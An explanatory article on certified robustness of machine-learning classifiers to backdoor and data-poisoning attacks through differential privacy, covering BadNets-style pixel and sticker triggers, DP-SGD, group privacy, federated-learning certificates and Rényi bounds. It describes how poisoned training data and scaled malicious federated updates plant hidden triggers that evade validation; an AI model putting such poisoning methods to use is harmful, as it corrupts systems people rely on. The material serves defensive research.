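# Certified robustness to backdoor attacks through differential privacy

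## Backdoor attacks, robustness certificates and differential privacy

In a backdoor attack, an attacker slips altered examples into a machine-learning model's training data. The trained model behaves normally on ordinary inputs but gives an answer the attacker chose whenever an input carries a particular mark, called the trigger. One defense is to prove that a limited number of altered examples could not have changed a given prediction. Such a proof can come from differential privacy, a mathematical definition that computer scientists devised to protect people whose records are in a database. Differentially private training limits how much any one record can affect the model, including a record supplied by an attacker.

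### A backdoor in a digit reader

The standard example comes from *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017). They used an ordinary neural network that, after clean training, correctly reads 99.5% of the digits in MNIST, a collection of small greyscale images of handwritten digits. They copied randomly chosen training images, brightened a single pixel in the bottom right corner of each copy (which is always dark in the clean images), and added the copies to the training set with false labels. For instance, a 1 with the bright pixel might have the label 5. They then retrained the network and tried all 90 pairings of a true digit with a false one.

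The attack raised the error rate on clean test images by at most 0.17 percentage points, and in some cases lowered it slightly. A user who checks the model on held-out clean data therefore sees nothing wrong. On test images with the bright pixel, the network gave the attacker's label at least 99.91% of the time.

Gu and colleagues then backdoored a traffic-sign detector, using a trigger about the size of a Post-it note. It averaged 89.3% accuracy on clean signs, compared with 90.0% for the clean detector, and classified 90.3% of stop signs with a yellow square on them as speed-limit signs. When they stuck a real yellow Post-it on a stop sign near their office and photographed it, the detector classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

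The digit attack still succeeded when backdoored images made up only 10% of the training set, but on MNIST that means thousands of images, and every guarantee discussed here holds only up to a fixed number of changed examples. *BadNets* also assumes that the attacker runs the training and can change the learning rate or even write the network's parameters by hand. Gu and colleagues sometimes had to adjust training settings to make the attack work. Differential privacy helps a defender who trains the model honestly on data that someone else may have tampered with, but it offers no protection against a dishonest trainer.

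*On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training against Backdoor Attacks* (2022) classifies later attacks by label and by trigger. In a dirty-label attack, the attacker relabels the poisoned examples, as above. In a clean-label attack, the attacker alters only images that already belong to the target class and keeps their labels. The trigger may be a local patch or spread over the whole image, as when the attacker blends in a faint picture or warps the image smoothly. A guarantee from private training holds however the attacker labels or alters the training images, because it covers any change to a given number of examples.

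### Attacks at training time and at test time

A backdoor attack combines data poisoning and evasion, which researchers usually study separately. In plain data poisoning, the attacker changes only the training set. Gu and colleagues cite a case from collaborative learning in which an attacker who poisoned 10% of the data caused one class to be misclassified 99% of the time. They point out that a validation set would have exposed the attack, since the damage showed on ordinary inputs. In an evasion attack, the attacker changes only the test input, adding a perturbation, often too small to see, that changes the model's prediction. The altered input is called an adversarial example. A backdoor attacker acts at both stages, first making the model respond to a trigger during training and then adding that trigger to a test input.

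*Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (2026) limits the attacker with a pair of budgets (R, ρ), where R is the maximum number of changes to the training set and ρ is the maximum distance the test input may move. Rose and Oprea (2026), in *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences*, set separate limits on the number of changed examples, the change to each example's features, the change to its label and the change to the test input. When ρ = 0, only the training data can change, so the certificate is training-only. A joint certificate covers changes to both the training data and the test input, which requires additional techniques.

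### What a certificate is

Most defences against attacks on neural networks are what Lecuyer, Atlidakis and colleagues (2018), in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Examples with Differential Privacy*, call best-effort: they are shown to stop the attacks known at the time, and then someone designs an attack around them. The paper's examples concern evasion attacks. One group proposed model distillation as a defence, and another broke it. Another group argued that slight camera movements would spoil adversarial images in the real world, but a later attack produced images that survive rotation and scaling. A best-effort defence may still work well in practice, but testing it against known attacks does not show whether it will stop new ones.

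A certificate is a proof that one prediction stays the same under every attack within a stated budget, including attacks that nobody has invented yet. Rose and Oprea define a classifier as robust at a given training set and test input if its prediction is the same for every other training set and test input that the attacker could produce. Each certificate covers one prediction, so a classifier can have a certificate for one image of a 7 and none for another. A certificate proves only that the prediction is stable, so a certified prediction can still be wrong. The lack of a certificate does not mean that an attacker could change the prediction.

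A certificate of radius R guarantees that a prediction stays the same when up to R training examples are changed. Certified accuracy at R is the share of test inputs that the classifier labels correctly and with a certificate at radius R. For example, suppose a classifier labels 950 of 1,000 test images correctly, and 700 of those predictions have certificates at radius 10 and 400 at radius 50. Certified accuracy is then 70% at R = 10 and 40% at R = 50. Certified accuracy never increases as R grows. If an attacker changes at most R training examples, accuracy on those test images cannot drop below the certified accuracy at R.

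A defender usually has only a training set that may already contain poisoned examples, not the clean one. A certificate for this set covers every dataset within R changes of it, including the clean dataset if the attacker made no more than R changes. In that case, the certified prediction is the one that clean data would have produced.

### Neighbouring datasets

Differential privacy compares what a procedure does on two neighbouring datasets, meaning datasets that are almost the same. There are two common definitions of "neighbouring". *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy* (Abadi, McMahan and colleagues, 2016) defines two training sets as neighbours if they differ by the addition or removal of one image-label pair. The other definition keeps the size of the dataset fixed and substitutes one record for another.

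Certified radii from different papers are hard to compare without checking what each paper counts as a change. A substitution is one removal plus one addition, so a certificate for 10 additions or removals covers only 5 substitutions. An attacker who adds backdoored copies, as Gu and colleagues did with the digits, makes additions, while one who relabels existing images makes substitutions. Rose and Oprea allow the attacker only to replace examples. The 2026 work on the primal-dual perspective allows additions and removals and analyses each mix of the two separately, which gives stronger certificates.

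### The definition, with numbers

Let M be a randomized procedure, such as a training algorithm that uses random noise, and let D and D′ be any two neighbouring datasets. M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every set S of possible outcomes,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

The inequality holds in both directions because D and D′ can be swapped. The probabilities are only over the procedure's randomness. Both datasets are fixed, and the guarantee must hold even for the worst possible pair.

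One of Abadi and colleagues' examples has ε ≈ 1.26 and δ = 10⁻⁵, so e^ε is about 3.5. Suppose that training on D gives a model that misreads a certain 7 in 1% of runs. If an attacker adds one example of any kind, the model misreads that 7 in at most about 3.5% of runs, so the correct label still comes out at least about 96.5% of the time. For a label that came out 60% of the time before the attack, the same inequality guarantees only about 17%. With ε = 0.1 the multiplier would be about 1.1, and one example could hardly change these probabilities.

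The δ is an additive allowance. An outcome that is impossible on one dataset may have a probability of up to δ on its neighbour. With the multiplier alone, that probability would have to be zero. Abadi and colleagues recommend a δ smaller than one over the number of records. The δ is part of the inequality that a prediction must satisfy to be certified, so a larger δ makes certificates harder to obtain but no less reliable. Lecuyer and colleagues note that δ is not a probability that their robustness test fails.

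### From models to predictions

The definition so far applies to trained models, but a certificate applies to a label. The post-processing property connects the two, because any computation on the output of an (ε, δ)-private procedure is itself (ε, δ)-private as long as it does not use the private data again.

The proof starts from a fixed test input x. Let S be the set of models that label x as a 7. The event "the model labels x as a 7" is then the same as the event "training produced a model in S". The definition of differential privacy covers every set of models, including S, so the probability of each label obeys the same bound as the probability of each set of models. This argument requires no knowledge of the network's internals, so it applies even to deep networks whose behaviour nobody can analyse directly. It does require x to stay the same. If the attacker also adds a trigger to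 x, the set of models that label it as a 7 changes, and the privacy of training alone no longer bounds the difference in probability.

### One step of private training

Abadi and colleagues make training private with DP-SGD, an algorithm that controls the influence of the data during training. They reject the simpler approach of training as usual and adding noise to the finished parameters, because in general there is no useful, tight description of how a neural network's final parameters depend on the data, and noise large enough for the worst case would ruin the model. DP-SGD modifies stochastic gradient descent, the usual training method, which repeatedly takes a random batch of examples, uses the gradient of the error on that batch to find the direction in which the parameters should move to reduce it, and takes a small step that way. With N training examples and an expected batch size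 of L, one step of DP-SGD goes as follows.

1. Draw a random batch by including each example independently with probability q = L/N.
2. Compute a separate gradient g for each example in the batch.
3. Clip each gradient to length C by replacing g with g / max(1, ‖g‖/C). A gradient no longer than C stays as it is, and a longer one keeps its direction and shrinks to length C.
4. Add up the clipped gradients, add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σC to every coordinate of the sum, and divide by L.
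5. Move the parameters against the resulting noisy average, by an amount that the learning rate sets.

Clipping limits how much one example can change the summed gradient. In ordinary training, an attacker could craft an example with a gradient large enough to outweigh the rest of the batch. After clipping, adding or removing one example changes the sum by at most the clipping norm C, and replacing one changes it by at most 2C. *How to DP-fy ML* (2023) stresses that each gradient must be clipped separately before averaging. When gradients are clipped for reasons unrelated to privacy, clipping the average is usually enough. Computing the separate gradients is also the slowest part of the algorithm.

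The noise hides the influence that a poisoned example still has after clipping. With clipping alone, the example would still move the parameters slightly, and the two neighbouring datasets would certainly lead to different models. With noise of standard deviation σC, a shift of at most C amounts to at most 1/σ standard deviations, or a quarter of one when σ = 4. The distributions of results with and without the poisoned example then overlap so heavily that any set of outcomes has a similar probability under both. Noise without clipping would not be enough, since a large enough gradient can stand out from any fixed amount of noise. *Adversary Instantiation* (2021) adds that post-processing also applies inside the algorithm, so once the gradient is private, using it to update the model loses no further privacy.

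The random batches also help, because an example has no influence on the steps it misses. In the example with ε ≈ 1.26, each batch holds 1% of the data on average and training runs for 10,000 steps, so each example takes part in about 100 of them. Its influence adds up over those steps, and the resulting ε depends heavily on the method used to account for it. Abadi and colleagues got 1.26 with their own accounting method, while the best general theorem then available gave 9.34 for the same training run. The first value allows probabilities to change by a factor of about 3.5, and the second by a factor of more than 11,000, so the second guarantee would place almost no limit on an attacker with one example.

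The algorithm that people analyse differs slightly from the one they run. Abadi and colleagues' proof assumes independent draws in step 1, but for efficiency their implementation shuffles the data and cuts it into groups of equal size. One may be willing to overlook this for a privacy claim, but a certificate is supposed to be a proof, and a proof about independently drawn batches does not strictly apply to shuffled ones. The algorithm has barely changed in ten years. *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026), which is about verifying that a training run was private, gives the same clipping and noise and differs only in dividing by the actual batch size.

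### The smoothed classifier

DP-SGD is random, so two runs on the same data give different models, which may classify the same image differently. Differential privacy bounds how often each prediction occurs across runs, but it cannot guarantee that a particular run will give the same prediction before and after an attack, because the prediction might have differed by chance anyway. Certificates therefore use a smoothed classifier, which returns the most probable class over all the randomness, to turn bounds on frequencies into guarantees about a definite prediction.

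In the simplest case, the randomness comes from training. The prediction is the label that would be most common among models produced by running the private algorithm on the dataset many times. If 93% of the models output 7 and 4% output 1, the prediction is 7, and an attacker would have to close a gap of 89 percentage points to change it. The proof uses p1, a lower bound on the probability of the top class, and p2, an upper bound on the probability of the runner-up. The larger the gap between them, the more poisoned examples the prediction can withstand. In practice, the defender trains many models and estimates p1 and p2 from their votes, which accounts for much of the computation needed for certification.

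The randomness can also be added to the input. To defend against evasion attacks, the defender classifies many copies of the test image, each with different random noise, and returns the most common answer. Random training can also be combined with random noise on the test input. Rose and Oprea explain that a single network can change its answer abruptly when its input changes slightly, but the average over many noisy versions cannot, because slightly different inputs produce nearly the same collection of noisy versions. The noise provides the stability, and the network only has to answer consistently enough to produce a clear majority.

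### How a privacy tool became a robustness tool

Research connecting robustness and privacy began in statistics, where robustness was first used to achieve privacy. In *Differential Privacy and Robust Statistics*, Dwork and Lei (2009) built private estimators from robust ones, which statisticians had designed to withstand outliers and measurement errors. A fuller version of the paper notes that one wild data point can move the mean arbitrarily far, whereas the median tends to stay where it is. An estimator that hardly reacts to any single record needs little noise to hide that record. However, robustness theorems assumed that the data came from something close to a well-behaved distribution, while privacy has to hold for every dataset. Dwork and Lei therefore had their algorithms first run a private test of how sensitive the estimate was on the data at hand, and refuse to answer if it looked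 too sensitive. According to Northeastern University's *From Robustness to Privacy and Back*, they also observed the converse, that private algorithms are robust, which is the property certificates rely on.

Nearly a decade later Lecuyer and colleagues applied the definition to test inputs, not to the training data. They treated an image as the database and its pixels as the records. If a network's scores are differentially private with respect to a few pixels, an attacker who changes only those few pixels cannot change the scores by much. They added a layer of random noise to the network, averaged its scores over many draws of the noise, and certified a prediction when the top score led by a wide enough margin. Post-processing preserves differential privacy, so the layers after the noise could take any form. This let them certify predictions of Inception, a large image classifier from Google,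 on ImageNet, whereas earlier certified defences had handled only small networks.

In *Data Poisoning against Differentially-Private Learners*, Ma, Zhu and Hsu (2019) returned to the original meaning of a record, a training example, and studied how private training affects an attacker who wants to corrupt the model. The attacker knows the whole training set, the learning algorithm and the noise distribution, but not the noise actually drawn, and may alter, add or delete up to k examples. Ma and colleagues proved a limit on how much such an attacker can achieve, and the limit weakens as k grows. Unlike Lecuyer and colleagues' defence, theirs needs randomness only in training, so the finished model can classify deterministically.

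## From a privacy guarantee to a limit on poisoned examples

Differential privacy limits how much a change to the training data can alter the probability of any set of trained models. An attacker usually wants to change an average, such as the mean loss on certain images, or a single predicted label. Limits on both effects follow from the definition by a short proof, and the way the proof is structured affects how many poisoned examples the result covers.

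### From probabilities to averages

Let h be any function that gives each trained model a number between 0 and B. It could be the model's confidence that a particular image shows a 7, in which case B = 1, or its loss on a list of images. Because training is random, h has an average over training runs, written E[h(M(D))]. For a quantity that is never negative, this average equals the area under the curve of the probability that it exceeds t:

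E[h(M(D))] = ∫₀ᴮ Pr[h(M(D)) > t] dt.

At each t, the models for which h exceeds t form a set, and the privacy definition covers every set. Moving from D to a neighbouring dataset D′ therefore costs a factor of e^ε and an extra δ at each t. Over a range of length B, the extra δ adds up to Bδ:

E[h(M(D))] ≤ e^ε · E[h(M(D′))] + Bδ.

Swapping the datasets and rearranging gives a lower bound, E[h(M(D′))] ≥ e^(−ε) · (E[h(M(D))] − Bδ). If ε = 0.5, δ = 10⁻⁵ and the models' average confidence in the label 7 is 0.8, then the average confidence after one changed example is still at least 0.485.

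The bound needs the upper limit B only when δ is above zero. Without that limit, the loss in the rare runs that δ allows for could be arbitrarily large, and could change the average by any amount.

### Several poisoned examples

The definition compares datasets that differ by one change. To cover R changes, line up a chain of datasets D₀, D₁, …, D_R in which each differs from the next by one change, with the original data at one end and the poisoned data at the other. The intermediate datasets need not exist anywhere, since the guarantee holds for every neighbouring pair. Applying it twice gives

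Pr[M(D₀) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · (e^ε · Pr[M(D₂) ∈ S] + δ) + δ = e^(2ε) · Pr[M(D₂) ∈ S] + (1 + e^ε)δ.

After R applications the multiplier is e^(Rε), and the additive term is δ(1 + e^ε + … + e^((R−1)ε)). That sum is a geometric series, so a procedure that is (ε, δ)-private for one change is (Rε, δ_R)-private for R changes, where

δ_R = δ · (e^(Rε) − 1)/(e^ε − 1).

This is generic group privacy, which holds for any private procedure but weakens quickly as the number of changes grows. With ε = 0.5, an outcome with 1% probability on the original data could reach about 12% after five changes. After ten changes, the bound exceeds 100% and rules nothing out. The additive term grows at the same rate. In Abadi and colleagues' example, with ε ≈ 1.26 and δ = 10⁻⁵, this term alone exceeds 1 at ten changes, so that guarantee gives no protection against an attacker who poisons ten examples.

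The decay is this fast partly because the argument assumes that each change does the worst possible damage to the same set of models, given the effects of the earlier changes. For DP-SGD, analyzing the noise directly gives a slower decay.

### How far an attacker can lower the average cost

Ma and colleagues describe the attacker's aim with a cost function, which is lower the closer the trained model is to what the attacker wants. The attacker minimizes J, the average cost over the randomness of training. They give three examples. In a parameter-targeting attack, the cost is half the squared distance between the trained parameters and parameters the attacker chose. In a label-targeting attack, the cost is the loss on chosen inputs with the attacker's labels. In a label-aversion attack, the cost is the negative of the loss on correctly labelled inputs, so lowering it means making more mistakes.

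A backdoor fits the second form if the chosen inputs all carry the trigger. The bound then applies to that trigger, because the triggered images stay fixed while only the model changes. But to calculate the bound, the defender needs the clean model's loss on those images, and so must know the trigger.

For a cost that is never negative, with δ = 0, an attacker who changes R examples cannot get below

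J(D′) ≥ e^(−Rε) · J(D).

With ε = 0.1 and R = 10, at least 37% of the original cost remains. For a cost that is never positive, the corresponding bound is J(D′) ≥ e^(Rε) · J(D), so the average loss in a label-aversion attack can grow by at most a factor of e^(Rε). With δ above zero and a cost between 0 and B, the first bound becomes

J(D′) ≥ max{ e^(−Rε) · (J(D) + Bδ/(e^ε − 1)) − Bδ/(e^ε − 1), 0 }.

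Solving the first bound for R shows that, when δ = 0, an attacker must change at least (ln τ)/ε examples, rounded up, to divide the cost by τ. At ε = 0.1, halving the cost takes at least 7 examples, and cutting it to a tenth takes at least 24. No finite number of changes brings the cost to exactly zero when δ = 0, but a positive δ removes this guarantee. If ε = 0.1, δ = 10⁻⁵ and the clean cost is half its maximum, the bound no longer rules out a cost of zero once the attacker changes 86 examples.

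These numbers are minimums, and an attacker may need many more. To find out how many, Ma and colleagues built attacks on private versions of logistic regression (a simple classifier) and ridge regression (which predicts a number). Some versions added noise to the function that training minimizes and others added it to the finished parameters, but none used DP-SGD.

The attacker first picks which examples to poison, using one of two methods. The simpler method ranks examples by how strongly a small change to each would affect the cost. The second lets the attacker alter every example, with a penalty for large alterations, and selects those that changed most. Gradient descent then adjusts the chosen examples to lower the cost. After each step, the attacker moves them back into the normal range of the data, since extreme values would be easy to spot. Ma and colleagues tried attacking the noisy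 learner directly and attacking the noise-free learner as a stand-in. Attacking the noisy learner directly, with examples chosen by the second method, generally worked best.

In the parameter-targeting attack on 317 artificial points in a plane, with ε = 0.1, the average cost was 3.43 with 10 points poisoned and 1.20 with all 317 poisoned. The bound for 317 changes is practically zero (a factor of e^(−31.7)), so the best attack's cost stayed far above it. One reason in this case is that the noise scatters the trained parameters around any target, so their average squared distance from it cannot be zero, whatever the training data.

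The attacks also worked on real data. In a dataset of spinal measurements from 310 patients, the attack aimed to make the learner classify ten similar abnormal cases as normal. With ε = 0.1, it pushed the average cost below 0.69, the loss of a classifier undecided between two labels, under both ways of adding noise. In a second dataset, of 1,598 red wines, the attack aimed to make the learner predict a high quality for one of the worst wines, and changing 100 wines (6.3%) substantially reduced the cost. This learner had ε = 1, so the bound rules out a tenfold reduction unless the attacker changes at least three wines.

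The experiments cannot show how much of the gap between three examples and a hundred is real protection, so a defender can rely only on the smaller number. Ma and colleagues suggest two causes for the gap: the bound uses only the privacy property, not how the learner works, and their attacks may not have been strong enough.

### A certificate for one prediction

A limit on J does not guarantee that any particular label stays the same. J averages over training runs and usually over several test inputs, so it may barely change even if the label of one input in ten does. A certificate needs the same bound for a single input, applied to two classes at once.

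Fix a test input x and let h equal 1 if the model gives x the label 7 and 0 otherwise. The average of h is then the probability of that label over training runs. With p1 as the lower bound for the top class and p2 as the upper bound for the runner-up, group privacy guarantees that, after R changes,

- the top class has a probability of at least e^(−Rε) · (p1 − δ_R), and
- every other class has a probability of at most e^(Rε) · p2 + δ_R.

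If the first number is larger than the second, the top class stays on top and the smoothed classifier's prediction cannot change. Rearranged, the condition is

p1 > e^(2Rε) · p2 + (1 + e^(Rε)) · δ_R.

With R = 1 it is the test that Lecuyer and colleagues used for changes to a test image, except that the privacy now belongs to the training algorithm. Xie, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Unraveling the Connections between Privacy and Certified Robustness in Federated Learning*, solved the condition for R. It holds for every R below

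K = (1/2ε) · ln[ (p1(e^ε − 1) + δ) / (p2(e^ε − 1) + δ) ].

A defender who knows ε and δ and has estimated p1 and p2 can compute the radius with a calculator. Xie and colleagues average the models' confidence in each class instead of counting their votes. The derivation is the same, since confidence also lies between 0 and 1.

This is a training-only certificate, so one for a clean image does not carry over to the same image with a trigger added.

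### Two radii from one guarantee

For a classifier with two classes, δ = 0, ε = 0.5 and p1 = 0.9 (so p2 = 0.1), the formula gives K = ln 9 ≈ 2.197, and the certified radius is R = 2. After two changes, the top class has a probability of at least 0.9/e ≈ 0.33, and the other class has at most 0.1 · e ≈ 0.27. After three changes, the two bounds are about 0.20 and 0.45, so the test fails.

These bounds describe a situation that cannot occur. With two classes the probabilities must add up to 1, so if the wrong class has at most 0.27, the right class has at least 0.73, not 0.33. It is enough to bound the probability of an error and check that it stays below one half:

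0.1 · e^(0.5R) < 0.5.

This holds for R = 3, where the error probability is at most 0.448, and fails for R = 4, where the bound is 0.739. The guarantee now covers one more poisoned example without any change to the training, the noise or the models, and the gain increases as the models agree more often.

| p1 (two classes, ε = 0.5, δ = 0) | Radius from bounding each class separately | Radius from bounding the error |
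|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 2 | 3 |
| 0.99 | 4 | 7 |
| 0.999 | 6 | 12 |

The reason is that the same factor changes a small probability by less than a large one. Multiplying an error of 0.001 by e^(0.5) raises it only to about 0.0016, whereas dividing 0.999 by e^(0.5) lowers it by almost 40 percentage points. With two classes, bounding the error is never worse.

With more classes, bounding each class's probability separately can certify a larger radius than bounding the error probability. Suppose the top class has a probability of 0.5 and no other class has more than 0.05. The error probability is then one half, so bounding it certifies nothing, while separate bounds certify R = 2. A defender can compute both radii and keep the larger. *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* criticizes earlier certificates for relying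 on a coarse description of privacy. Its test considers all the (ε, δ) pairs that a procedure satisfies and uses the most favourable pair for each class. In the example with p1 = 0.9, it also gives R = 3.

### Privacy for whole participants

The derivation also holds when neighbouring datasets differ by one person's entire contribution instead of one training example, and R then counts people. This matters most in federated learning, where phones or hospitals train a shared model without pooling their data. In each round, a server sends the current model to some of the participants. Each participant trains it further on its own data and returns the change in the parameters, called an update. The server then adds the average update to the model.

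For user-level privacy, the server clips each participant's whole update to a fixed length C, adds up the updates and adds Gaussian noise. This is DP-SGD with a participant's update in place of an example's gradient. Even if an attacker fills a device with poisoned images or writes the update by hand, the clipped update has a length of at most C. The same limit applies if the attacker multiplies a malicious update by 50 or 100, a common way to overpower honest participants. Private training normally offers no protection against a dishonest trainer, but here the protection holds even if participants train dishonestly, as long as the server clips and adds noise as promised.

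For instance-level privacy, the unit is again a single example, and each participant runs DP-SGD on its own data. Each example belongs to only one participant, so the ε of the whole system is the largest ε of any participant. The attacker can now alter data but must run the prescribed training program. Xie and colleagues consider this assumption realistic because users often run fixed programs on their devices. The certificate does not cover an attacker who tampers with the program.

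User-level privacy implies instance-level privacy with the same ε and δ. Deriving user-level privacy from instance-level privacy requires applying group privacy to all of a participant's examples, and with a few hundred examples the resulting bound is useless. On MNIST with ε ≈ 0.4, Xie and colleagues certified robustness to up to about 12 poisoned images at the instance level and about 5 malicious participants at the user level. By their count, those 5 participants could hold some 1,250 poisoned images. The figure of 5 is only approximate, because they also give about 4 participants at ε = 0.63, which they call the best setting. The comparison between levels is rough because the instance-level system had 10 participants and the user-level system had 200.

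The stronger user-level guarantee reduces accuracy. Models trained to distinguish only 0s from 1s in MNIST reached 89.15% accuracy on clean images with user-level training at ε = 0.42, and 99.57% with instance-level training at ε = 0.36.

The difference between adding and replacing also matters at the user level. The noise is proportional to C, the most that adding or removing one clipped update can change the sum. An honest participant who turns malicious replaces one clipped update with another, which can change the sum by up to 2C. On a strict reading, the user-level radii may therefore apply to participants who are added or removed, and the guarantee may cover only half as many who are replaced.

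### How many participants the certificates cover

Xie and colleagues tested three tasks with two classes each: the digits 0 and 1 from MNIST, airplanes and birds from CIFAR (a set of small colour photographs), and positive and negative tweets from the Sent140 dataset. The user-level systems had 200 participants for the images and 805 for the tweets. They trained up to 1,000 models per setting to estimate the average confidences.

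Stronger privacy does not always give a larger radius. In the formula for K, a smaller ε increases K directly, but the additional noise makes the models less certain, which brings p1 and p2 closer together and reduces K. The ε that gave certification against the largest number of malicious participants was about 0.63 for MNIST, 0.15 for CIFAR and 0.22 for the tweets. At these values the MNIST models were still 97% accurate, but the CIFAR and tweet models were probably too inaccurate for most uses. Accuracy had fallen from 82% without privacy to 64% on CIFAR, and from 64% to about 55% on the tweets, where guessing would give about 50%.

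More moderate settings on CIFAR gave the following results, each from 100 trained models.

| ε (CIFAR, user level) | Accuracy without an attack | Certified accuracy, 2 participants | 3 participants | 5 participants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.77 | 88.05% | 17.65% | 1.40% | 0% |
| 0.65 | 87.35% | 28.15% | 4.30% | 0% |
| 0.53 | 86.45% | 37.75% | 11.45% | 0% |
| 0.32 | 85.20% | 48.50% | 21.85% | 0.35% |

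Here, lowering ε from 0.77 to 0.32 reduced ordinary accuracy by less than 3 percentage points and increased certified accuracy against attacks by 3 participants more than fifteenfold. Certified accuracy against attacks by 10 participants was zero at every ε, although the models stayed above 82% accurate under the attacks that Xie and colleagues ran. *Your Privacy My Cloak* (2026) also studies backdoor attacks on private federated learning.

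Much of the limit comes from δ. Xie and colleagues follow a common rule that sets δ slightly below one over the number of participants, which for 200 participants gives 0.0029. Even if every model were certain of the same label (p1 = 1 and p2 = 0), the formula would give K ≈ 4.5 at ε = 0.63, so no improvement in the models could certify robustness to a fifth poisoned participant at that setting. The instance-level experiments used δ = 10⁻⁵, which restricts K less.

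The radius also depends on how precisely the defender knows p1 and p2. The main experiments treat the average over 1,000 models as the true average. To get a certificate that holds with 99% confidence, Xie and colleagues subtract a margin of √(ln 100 / 2,000) ≈ 0.048 from the top class's average and add it to the runner-up's. In the earlier example with ε = 0.5, an observed 0.9 would become 0.852, and the two radii would shrink from 2 to 1 and from 3 to 2.

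Training the extra models accounts for nearly all of the computation. On the tweets, private training took 6.11 seconds per round and ordinary training 6.06, while computing the certificates from the finished models took 0.04 seconds. Each extra model also weakens privacy because it is trained on the same data. With 70 CIFAR models at ε ≈ 0.145, the total ε was about 10.15, which is weak protection for the people in the dataset. The certificate can still use 0.145 because it concerns the distribution of models from a single run. At 80% confidence, that experiment certified robustness to backdoors from up to 4 participants.

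A tighter analysis of ε can enlarge the radius without changing the training. Xie and colleagues compared their analysis of one instance-level algorithm with an earlier one that ignored the random choice of participants in each round. After 200 rounds, each with a third of the participants, their analysis gave ε = 0.87 instead of 2.70 for the same amount of noise. If p1 = 0.9, p2 = 0.1 and δ is negligible, the formula then certifies robustness to one poisoned example instead of none.

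Xie and colleagues also extended Ma and colleagues' lower limit on the attacker's cost to federated learning, calling it certified attack inefficacy, and added an upper limit. For a backdoor, the cost is the loss on triggered images with the attacker's label, so a high value means that the attack has failed. The lower limit was close to the measured cost when there were few attackers or the attack was strong, but moved away from it as the number of attackers grew. Unlike certified accuracy, this measure improved whenever ε became smaller. It is therefore not enough for choosing ε by itself, because a model that learns nothing from its data also learns no backdoor.

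With all ten classes of MNIST or CIFAR, the models needed a larger ε to stay reasonably accurate, and the certified numbers of participants were small. Generic group privacy gives an especially loose bound at a large ε, since every additional change multiplies the bound by another e^ε. According to Rose and Oprea, Liu and colleagues improved on this in 2023 by analysing group privacy for the kind of noise that DP-SGD adds.

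## Counting several poisoned examples in private training

Generic group privacy uses only the ε and δ of the whole training run, not the way the run sampled its data. DP-SGD draws a small random batch at every step, so even an attacker with many poisoned examples rarely gets several of them into the same batch. An analysis that counts the poisoned examples in each batch can therefore certify a larger radius for the same training run.

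The CIFAR-10 experiments in *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* use a training set of 50,000 photographs and an average batch size of 128, so each photograph enters a given batch with probability q = 128/50,000 = 0.00256. The noise has a standard deviation of three times the clipping norm (σ = 3). If an attacker adds 100 poisoned photographs, the number in one batch follows a binomial distribution with a mean of 0.256.

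| Poisoned photographs in the batch | Probability |
|---|---|
| 0 | 77.4% |
| 1 | 19.9% |
| 2 | 2.5% |
| 3 or more | 0.2% |

The probability that all 100 poisoned photographs land in the same batch is about 10⁻²⁵⁹. Most poisoned batches contain only one, which moves the sum of the gradients by at most a third of the noise's standard deviation.

To use these numbers, the analysis has to compare the clean and poisoned datasets within one step, with all 100 changes at once, and then combine the steps. Generic group privacy instead combines the steps for one changed example and then multiplies.

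### Rényi differential privacy

Combining thousands of steps requires a measure of privacy that adds up well. Ilya Mironov proposed one in 2017, called Rényi differential privacy. For two distributions P and Q and a number α > 1, called the order, the Rényi divergence is

D_α(P‖Q) = 1/(α − 1) · ln ∫ Q(z) · (P(z)/Q(z))^α dz.

The ratio P(z)/Q(z) is how many times more likely the outcome z is under P than under Q. If the two distributions are identical, the ratio is always 1 and the divergence is 0. A procedure is (α, λ)-Rényi private if the divergence of order α between its output distributions on any two neighbouring datasets is at most λ. A higher α gives more weight to outcomes with a large ratio, even extremely rare ones.

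For two Gaussians with the same standard deviation σ and means a distance Δ apart, the divergence is αΔ²/(2σ²). If one poisoned example entered every batch and moved the sum by a full clipping norm, the divergence per step would be 1/9, or about 0.11, with σ = 3 and α = 2. At a sampling rate of 0.00256, the divergence per step is only about 0.00000077.

The values for separate steps add up because the likelihood ratio for a sequence of results is the product of the ratios for the individual steps. Raised to the power α, it is still a product, and the logarithm turns that product into a sum. T steps that are each (α, λ)-Rényi private are therefore (α, Tλ)-Rényi private together. This holds even though each step starts from the parameters that the previous one produced, because λ is a bound for every starting point. Eight passes through CIFAR-10 take 3,125 steps, so the total for one poisoned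 example at order 2 is about 0.0024.

Abadi and colleagues' accounting method was a forerunner of this one. Converting a Rényi guarantee into a pair (ε, δ) loses some precision, but a certificate does not need the conversion. A Rényi guarantee bounds probabilities directly. For every set S of models,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ (e^λ · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S])^((α−1)/α).

### A group bound for one step of DP-SGD

Liu, Cullen and colleagues (2023), in *Enhancing the Antidote*, built a certificate on this inequality. They write SG for the Rényi guarantee of the sampled Gaussian mechanism, which is the combination of random batches and Gaussian noise in DP-SGD. For a single step with one changed example, the guarantee is SG(α, q, σ). For R changed examples, they gave the bound

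D_α ≤ SG(α, 1 − (1 − q)^R, σ).

A batch misses all R poisoned examples with probability (1 − q)^R, so it contains at least one with probability 1 − (1 − q)^R. The formula replaces them with a single example that the algorithm draws more often. In the CIFAR-10 setting with R = 100, the sampling rate rises from 0.00256 to about 0.226 while the noise stays at 3.

The certificate follows in the same way as with (ε, δ). Let λ be the total over all steps for R changes. After the attack,

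- the top class has a probability of at least e^(−λ) · p1^(α/(α−1)), and
- every other class has a probability of at most (e^λ · p2)^((α−1)/α).

The prediction is safe if the lower bound for the top class exceeds the upper bound for every other class. With λ = 0.5, α = 10, p1 = 0.9 and p2 = 0.05, for example, the top class keeps at least 0.54 and no other class gets more than 0.11. Since the inequality holds at every order for which the defender knows λ, the defender can choose the order that gives the tightest result for each bound separately. Because λ grows with R, a binary search can find the largest R for which the prediction is safe.

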